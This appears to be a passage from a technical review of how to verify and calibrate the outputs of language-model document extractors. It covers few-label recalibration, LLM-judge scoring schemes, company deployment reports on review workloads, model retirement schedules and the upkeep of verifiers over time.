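Trained classifiers also did worse on unfamiliar material in question-answering experiments. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 classifiers on the internal features of language models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, one of the best classifiers scored 0.63 for Llama 3.1 8B's short answers on familiar questions and between 0.26 and 0.46 on unfamiliar ones. Classifiers trained separately on each data set still did well, so here too the features still contained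 the information needed to judge the answers. The probability Llama gave its own answer requires no training, so it does not depend on which questions a classifier was trained on. It scored 0.57 on short answers but was no better than chance on long ones. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that linear classifiers trained on different tasks mostly have weights pointing in very different directions, and transfer only when the directions are similar.

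### About 120 new labels

If the information is still in the features, a few labels from the new form should be enough to find it again. Harikrishnan and colleagues kept the locating model fixed and continued training the scoring network on small labelled samples of each form. They then tested it on other documents of that form.

| Labelled fields (Form-NLU / VRDU) | Box, Form-NLU | Box, VRDU | Value, Form-NLU | Value, VRDU |
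|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.641 | 0.675 | 0.605 | 0.841 |
| 117 / 124 | 0.905 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 0.745 |
| 292 / 253 | 0.931 | 0.849 | 0.872 | 0.749 |
| 4,376 / 358 | 0.971 | 0.871 | 0.960 | 0.769 |

For boxes, about 120 labels gave roughly 80 percent of the gain from using all the labels. A new network trained on the same 117 Form-NLU fields scored only 0.841, so starting from the old network still helped. But the new network did better than the old one did without new labels, even though the old one had learned from more than 600 times as many fields, all from other documents.

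The results for values are different, and the paper's main text doesn't discuss them here. On Form-NLU, 117 labels recovered a little over half of the available gain. On VRDU, 124 labels lowered the AUROC from 0.841 to 0.745, and even 358 labels did not restore it. A likely reason is that Gemini was right on 86 percent of the VRDU fields, so 124 labels include only about 17 wrong values. The test documents probably contain about 20 more, too few to measure the loss precisely. A company whose extractor is already accurate on a new form should therefore compare the retrained verifier with the old one before switching, and will need more than 120 labels to do so.

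The 117 Form-NLU fields came from only ten documents, and the 124 VRDU fields from fifty. Errors tend to cluster within a document, since a bad scan can spoil every field on a page. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, found that this clustering roughly halves the effective size of a labelled sample of receipts and forms. For setting a threshold, 117 fields from ten documents may be only about as useful as 60 fields from separate documents.

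When only the probabilities are wrong, the company can correct them without retraining the verifier, as with the trivia questions in the previous section. Harikrishnan and colleagues rescaled the scores on the unfamiliar forms with a single number fitted on 100 labelled fields. This lowered the ECE in every case, but only to between 0.069 and 0.354.

*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) had better results with a classifier that combines GPT-4o's token probabilities with OCR and layout checks. Kumar trained it on invoices and applied it unchanged to receipts. The AUROC fell from 0.928 to 0.858, a smaller drop than on either of VERDICT's forms, and recalibration on labelled receipts lowered the ECE from 0.237 to 0.025. Kumar suggests that about 165 labels are enough for recalibration, but the experiment fitted each correction on four fifths of the 828 labelled fields, or about 660 labels.

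### Claude Haiku 4.5 as the extractor

Harikrishnan and colleagues also replaced Gemini 3 Flash with Claude Haiku 4.5, a less accurate extractor, but kept the tuned locating model and the configuration. The table shows the AUROC for values, with the share of correct values in brackets.

| Extractor | Familiar | Form-NLU | VRDU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.940 (60.0%) | 0.611 (77.2%) | 0.783 (86.4%) |
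| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.956 (42.6%) | 0.692 (54.0%) | 0.753 (60.7%) |

Switching the extractor changed the AUROC by at most 0.08, whereas switching the documents lowered it by 0.16 to 0.33. The AUROC for boxes changed by at most 0.023 between extractors. The verifier's failures therefore depend much more on the kind of document than on the extractor.

It is unclear whether this tests transfer, because the paper doesn't specify whether they refitted the scoring network on Haiku's values. It describes "the same calibrator" with identical data splits and random seeds, which could mean either the same trained network or the same training procedure.

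The results don't settle whether the network was refitted for Haiku. At a threshold of 0.90 on familiar documents, the network accepted 71 percent of Gemini's right values and 6 percent of its wrong ones. If an unchanged network accepted the same shares of Haiku's right and wrong values, it would accept 34 percent of all Haiku's values, and about 90 percent of those would be right. These figures are close to the reported 35 and 90.4 percent. But under the same assumption, the average score would exceed the share of right values by about 0.07, and the ECE can't be smaller than that gap. The reported ECE is 0.044, which fits a refitted network better, unless Haiku's errors were easier to detect.

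If they did refit it, the experiment shows that the method works with a second extractor, but a company would still need labels for each new one. Gurram ran such an experiment on receipts, refitting a scoring model for each of Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open Qwen2.5-14B. The threshold was intended to keep errors to at most 10 percent of accepted fields, and the average error rate was between 9 and 10 percent for all three extractors. The accepted share was 33 percent for Sonnet, 17 percent for Haiku and 15 percent for Qwen, so the main effect of a weaker extractor was that reviewers had more fields to check. The target was met only on average, since the error rate exceeded 10 percent in 38 to 47 percent of the random splits of the data.

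### An AUROC of 0.980 with 1 percent accepted

VERDICT's best-looking result for boxes comes from its least useful system, the untuned locating model on Form-NLU, which put the box in the right place for only 117 of 6,229 fields. The scoring network with all features had an AUROC of 0.980 and an ECE of 0.006 for these boxes. At a threshold of 0.50, it accepted 1 percent of them, and 64 percent of the accepted boxes were right, which is about 40 right boxes in 535 documents.

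An AUROC of 0.980 means that, on average, 2 percent of the wrong boxes score higher than a right one. With 6,112 wrong boxes, that is about 122, more than the total number of right boxes. The low ECE is also easy to achieve, because almost every box is wrong and a network that scores nearly all of them close to zero is nearly always well calibrated.

The tuned locating model does far worse on the same forms, with an AUROC of 0.636 and an ECE of 0.210. At the same threshold, it accepts 77 percent of the boxes, and 68 percent of those are correct, which gives about 3,300 correct boxes instead of 40. Harikrishnan and colleagues therefore always report precision together with the accepted share.

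Precision also has to be compared with the base rate, which is in the table's "Accept everything" column. The other columns show the tuned system's precision, with the accepted share in brackets.

| Target and documents | Accept everything | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value, familiar | 60.0% | 88.4% (62%) | 94.5% (45%) |
| Value, Form-NLU | 77.2% | 81.7% (74%) | 81.9% (34%) |
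| Value, VRDU | 86.4% | 95.4% (49%) | 97.7% (16%) |
| Box, familiar | 85.2% | 89.8% (92%) | 95.9% (67%) |
| Box, Form-NLU | 58.6% | 68.4% (77%) | 66.8% (54%) |
| Box, VRDU | 69.9% | 84.2% (58%) | 74.5% (23%) |

According to the paper, fine-tuning gives the system a usable range of thresholds on all three sets, but on both unfamiliar forms a stricter threshold made the accepted boxes less accurate. For Form-NLU values, a threshold of 0.90 sends two-thirds of the fields to a person and lowers the error rate among the rest only from 23 to 18 percent.

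None of this makes AUROC a faulty measure. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) argues that nobody should expect a measure of ranking to reflect the costs of errors. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the area under the precision-recall curve, a popular substitute when right answers are rare, is not generally better.

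A more practical measure is the share of fields a company can accept at a fixed error rate. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports it for a verifier built at the Singapore bank OCBC. The verifier had almost the same AUROC on invoices (0.911) as on advertising order forms (0.921), but with at most 10 percent errors, it could accept 39 percent of the invoice fields and 61 percent of the order-form fields. This is partly because the extractor was right more often on the order forms (63 percent of the time, against 52 percent on invoices). The researchers retrained the verifier for each data set, so these figures don't measure transfer.

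Kumar reports that 99.1 percent of accepted values are right in a case where 73 percent of all values are right and the system accepts 80 percent of all values. At least one of these three numbers must be wrong, because even with a perfect verifier, at most 73/80 of the accepted values, or about 91 percent, could be right.

### Invented, missing and misplaced values

Gemini so rarely invented a value in these documents that Harikrishnan and colleagues could not study such errors. If an extractor adds a zoom lens to the Canon caption, the locating model should return no box and the text check should find no match, but it is unknown how reliably the scoring network would reject the value. The system also accepts the extractor's nulls without looking for values that the extractor missed.

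Some schemas in the data had several fields of the same type, such as an issue date and a due date. For these fields, the AUROC for values was 0.05 to 0.13 lower than for other fields in all six combinations of documents and locating model. As with other real values in the wrong field, the text check helps little when the extractor confuses two dates, and the locating model can draw a perfect box around the wrong date.

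## Reports from companies that run extraction systems

Few companies publish what happens after they put an extraction system into use, and many of those that do sell one. Goh and Mueller work at Cleanlab, which sells tools for scoring language models' outputs. They argue that trained error detectors need retraining for every new model. They surveyed companies that extract data with language models and found that the companies didn't want to train a detector, because it would have meant labelling data and hosting another model, and their teams were busy getting good outputs from the extractor. Goh and Mueller do not report how many companies they surveyed or what they asked. If most were Cleanlab's customers, they had already chosen a product that needs no training, and other companies might answer differently.

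### Five calls to a judge

Their alternative, CONSTRUCT, sends five prompts to an LLM judge at the same time. Each prompt contains the original request, the document, the schema and the extractor's answer, but sets a different task.

| Call | The judge's task | Score for each field | Score for the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Argue that the answer is wrong, then rate it from 0 to 100 | None | The rating |
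| 2 | Rate every field from 0 to 100 | The rating | Harmonic mean of the field scores |
| 3 | Pick one of five levels for every field, from "Certain" to "Likely Incorrect" | 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 or 0 | Harmonic mean of the field scores |
| 4 | List the fields that seem wrong or incomplete, then rate the answer from 0 to 100 | 0.1 if listed, 0.9 if not | The rating |
| 5 | Weigh the evidence for every field, list the doubtful ones, then rate the answer from 0 to 10 | 0.1 if listed, 0.9 if not | The rating |

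CONSTRUCT rescales all ratings to a range of 0 to 1. A field's final score is the plain average of its four scores, and a document's is the plain average of its five. Suppose the extractor outputs a 24–70mm lens that the Canon caption doesn't mention. If call 2 rates the lens at 0.10, call 3 returns "Uncertain" (0.25), call 4 lists the lens (0.1) and call 5 doesn't list it (0.9), the field's score is (0.10 + 0.25 + 0.1 + 0.9)/4, or 0.34.

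The harmonic mean of n scores is n divided by the sum of their reciprocals. A document is wrong if any of its fields is wrong, so one bad field should lower the document's score sharply. If five of the caption's fields score 0.95 and the lens scores 0.10, the ordinary average is 0.81, but the harmonic mean is 6/(5/0.95 + 1/0.10) = 0.39. The effect weakens as the number of fields grows. With 56 fields, as in one of Goh and Mueller's data sets, the harmonic mean is 0.82 if one field scores 0.10 and the other 55 score 0.95.

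Goh and Mueller designed the scores to rank errors, not to estimate how often they occur, so the harmonic mean of several scores is not a probability either. Six fields at 0.95 have a harmonic mean of 0.95, but if those scores were probabilities and the errors were independent, all six fields would be right only 74 percent of the time. A company therefore needs labelled values to choose a threshold.

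A separate call for each field would be simpler, but the cost grows with the number of fields. One company that tried this with more than 50 fields hit its provider's rate limit. Goh and Mueller report that dropping any one of the five calls lowered the AUROC by 3.2 to 5.7 percent, while adding more calls raised it by less than 1 percent.

### Results on frontier models

Goh and Mueller tested CONSTRUCT on outputs from five models and four data sets, which cover names and amounts in financial news, personal information, insurance claims, and facts about small data tables. The table shows how often the two strongest models were right, in percent. A document counts as right only if all its fields are right.

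| Data set | Fields | GPT-5, fields | GPT-5, documents | Gemini 3 Pro, fields | Gemini 3 Pro, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 7 | 94.9 | 70.0 | 93.5 | 62.4 |
| Personal information | 56 | 97.9 | 46.0 | 97.9 | 44.0 |
| Insurance claims | 4, with subfields | 76.7 | 30.0 | 77.5 | 30.0 |
| Data tables | 7 | 95.6 | 76.0 | 96.4 | 77.0 |

A small judge model can help find the errors of a much stronger extractor. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge throughout, CONSTRUCT's document scores had the highest AUROC for all five extractors on all four data sets, ahead of a single judge call and, where the API returned them, token probabilities. Its field scores beat both a judge that rated all fields in one call and one that made a separate call for each field.

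However, the competing judges used a poor prompt. Goh and Mueller adapted it from a general chatbot evaluation, and it has the judges rate helpfulness, depth and creativity as well as accuracy, while CONSTRUCT's prompts cover only whether the values are right. Some of CONSTRUCT's lead may come from this difference. Goh and Mueller also didn't test a trained verifier, and in the SafePassage study a small trained encoder beat a GPT-4.1 judge.

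They write that scores like these let teams check 1 to 5 percent of cases by hand and automate the rest. Their benchmark doesn't support such a low figure. GPT-5 made at least one error in 30 of every 100 financial texts. Even if the scores were perfectly accurate and people checked five of those 30, 25 of the 95 unchecked texts would still contain an error. The companies they have in mind may have easier documents or accept more errors.

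### Errors in the reference answers

Goh and Mueller built or cleaned their own data sets because they found many wrong labels in every public one they examined. In the reference answers for a set of financial texts, Louisiana has the label "geopolitical entity" and Texas has the label "location". In a set of personal information, the date of an examination, 18/01/1960, appears as a date of birth. A set of lease contracts gives "five years" as the end date of one lease. Goh and Mueller do not give error rates.

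Such mistakes would corrupt a verifier's training data, because the labels come from comparing the extractor's values with the reference. Suppose an extractor gets 970 of 1,000 values right, and 2 percent of the reference values are wrong. About 19 correct values are then labeled wrong, along with the 30 real errors, so about 40 percent of the verifier's examples of wrong values are in fact correct. This share grows as the extractor improves. A company can find many of these cases by rechecking only the values that disagree with the reference, about 50 in this example.

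Some disagreements come from the field definitions, so rechecking individual values won't resolve them. For the financial texts, Goh and Mueller merged "geopolitical entity" into "location" and dropped five other fields whose meaning was unclear.

### A grader that corrects the extractor

Box sells document storage and a system that uses a language model to extract fields from the stored documents. *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (Han and Jalagam, 2025) describes a second language model that Box uses to grade the extractor. The grader receives the document, the field definitions and the extracted values. It returns a score for each field and its own value for any field it marks as wrong. Han and Jalagam tested it on a public set of contracts labelled by legal experts.

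| Comparison | All cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor's values match the reference | 73.3% | 61.1% |
| Grader's values match the reference | 80.5% | 76.6% |
| Grader's values match the extractor's | 86.3% | 78.4% |

Han and Jalagam suggest that checking a proposed value is easier than finding one in a long contract. They may be right, but the grader also had the benefit of a second attempt, and they don't compare it with a second extraction from scratch.

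The last row of the table implies that the grader missed many errors. If each pair of values either matches or doesn't, the grader and the extractor agreed on 86.3 of every 100 values, and at most 73.3 of those can be right. The grader therefore repeated at least 13 of the extractor's 26.7 errors, or about half. On the hard cases, it repeated at least 44 percent of the extractor's errors.

Box can't log customers' documents for privacy reasons, so it monitors its live system using the grader's scores. Its dashboard showed an estimated success rate of 82.1 percent overall, with 100 percent for languages and products and 49.5 percent for ordinal numbers. If the grader accepts wrong answers as often on customers' documents as it did on the contracts, the true success rate is well below 82.1 percent. Han and Jalagam report a highest F1 of 0.48 on Box's own set of lease contracts, which have more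 than 40 fields.

### How much work is left for people

The Italian software company Tesisquare reports that people reviewed about 15 percent of the 955 documents its invoice system had processed by January 2026 (Gosmar and Zenezini, 2026, *MADP*). Documents went to review when the extractor's confidence was low or when the extracted values broke a rule, such as the requirement that subtotal plus tax equal the total. A review took about 45 seconds, compared with 120 seconds to process an invoice by hand. The paper also reports 97 percent automation, but that figure includes reviewed documents and excludes only the 3 percent that went to older software or a manual portal.

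Gosmar and Zenezini project that a company with 100,000 invoices a year would need 7 employees instead of 23. Their timings don't support these figures. At 120 seconds each, 100,000 invoices take about 3,300 hours, which is work for two full-time employees, but they assign 20 to data entry and validation. Reviewing 15,000 invoices at 45 seconds each takes under 200 hours, but they assign five people to it. Other companies can use the review rate and review time, but the staffing figures depend mostly on assumptions about overhead.

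Jin and colleagues built a verifier at OCBC, a bank that has no product to sell here but has stricter requirements. With two extractors instead of one, the verifier could accept 49 to 72 percent of fields on three public data sets with at most 10 percent errors. When the extractors disagreed, the system kept the value with the higher score. But the researchers call a single wrong amount or account number a critical error, so 10 percent seems a lenient target for a bank. Lowering the limit to 5 percent reduced the accepted share on real invoices from 49 to 28 percent. These results are from an experiment, and the bank's actual review rate may be different.

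In medicine, people still check most extracted data. *Automated data collection in cancer care* surveyed cancer registries in Britain and elsewhere in Europe. Of the 15 that used automation, 12 kept people involved to ensure quality, and only one used automation for every registration. Researchers at Carta Healthcare, which sells clinical data abstraction, report in *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (2026) that language models were far less accurate than human abstractors on heart registries. Accuracy fell steadily as questions required more clinical judgement.

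These reports are good evidence of costs, workloads and working habits. They can't isolate the effect of a verifier, because none compares the same system with and without one. A study in Bangladesh comes closer to doing so and shows why the comparison matters. In *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records*, Munim, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe a system that their company, AI Geolab, built for government use. The records must stay in government offices, so the company fine-tuned an open 3-billion-parameter model and runs it on site. A page gets a quick check if the model's token probabilities are high in every field, and a full review otherwise. On test pages from a register index, 53 percent qualified for the quick check, and 99.3 percent of those were entirely correct.

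Munim and colleagues timed four operators, who typed half of their pages from scratch and corrected the model's drafts for the other half. On index pages, the operators were 3.0 times as fast with the drafts, and no less accurate. They were 3.3 times as fast on the quick-check pages and 2.9 times as fast on the pages that got a full review, so most of the time saved came from the drafts themselves, and the confidence rule added little. On full land records, they were 4.7 times as fast on the quick-check pages and 1.9 times as fast on the full-review pages, although the quick-check pages were probably also easier.

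Measuring a verifier's own effect would take a different experiment. A company could give reviewers the same kind of drafts for every document, let the verifier choose which fields they check in a random half of the documents, and choose the same number of fields at random in the other half. The difference in remaining errors between the two halves would be the verifier's effect.

### How long a model lasts

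Companies have to repeat such measurements because providers keep retiring the models. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three for specialised variants, but may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. The table lists some of the retirements on OpenAI's schedule and each model's age, counted from the date in its version name.

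| Model version | Notice | Shutdown | Age at shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini (April 2025) | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 21 months |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-5.4 nano (March 2026) | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 12 months |

Model lifetimes seem to be getting shorter, but the table exaggerates the trend because newer models that will last longer are not on the schedule yet. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 have only three months between notice and shutdown on the schedule, half the period promised in the general policy. Microsoft sets its own timetable for the models it hosts. According to its *model retirements*, a generally available model retires 18 months after launch, and new customers lose access after 12.

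All of CONSTRUCT's published results use GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. A company that uses an LLM judge has to retest the judge's scores when either the judge or the extractor changes. A small trained verifier runs on the company's own hardware and has no shutdown date, so it needs retesting only when the extractor changes.

### Keeping a verifier in working order

When a provider announces that it will retire a model, OpenAI advises customers to compare the old and new models' outputs, speed and cost on representative requests. If a company uses labelled documents for this, it can also find out whether its verifier needs recalibration, a new threshold or retraining.

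The company needs separate documents for setting the threshold and for testing it. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds that nobody should relax the threshold after seeing the test errors. If no threshold meets the target, people have to review everything. For the land records, Munim and colleagues chose the lowest threshold that gave 99 percent accuracy in one group of villages. In other villages, it accepted 70 percent of pages, and 98.7 percent of those were correct, just below the target. A stricter threshold that included a statistical safety margin reached 99.2 percent accuracy but accepted only 55 percent of pages.

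Between model changes, the reviewers' corrections can serve as labels, but they cover only the values that the verifier rejected. Suppose the system accepts 8,000 of 10,000 values, with 1 percent wrong, and refers the other 2,000, with 30 percent wrong. An error rate estimated from the reviewers' labels would be 30 percent, while the true rate is 6.8 percent. The labels also leave out the 80 wrong values that the verifier accepted, which it most needs to learn from. The company therefore has to check a random sample of accepted values too. Jin and colleagues point out that banks must do this anyway, and suggest using the results to update the verifier.

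A random sample of accepted values has to be fairly large to show that the error rate is low. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), experts reviewing data from clinical trial protocols confirmed 35 of the 40 values with the lowest confidence and all 24 values in a random sample. Finding no errors in 24 values is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 12 percent. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1 percent, a company would have to check about 300 accepted values and find no errors.

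Checking accepted values won't reveal fields that the extractor has stopped filling in. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026), which describes a prototype for insurance claims, recommends monitoring how often each field has a value. If the share of invoices with an extracted due date drops from 90 to 70 percent in the week after a model change, the extractor is probably missing dates. This check needs no labels, so a company can run it every day.

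Changing the prompt can alter the extractor's errors, just as changing the model can. Tesisquare's system rewrites its prompts whenever reviewers correct an error and applies the new version to documents already in the queue. A company that works this way and uses a trained verifier would need to record which prompt produced each value and repeat the tests after larger changes.

The reviewers need checking as well. Munim and colleagues did not measure whether people who confirm page after page with a single key eventually stop looking at them. A company can test this by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers approve.
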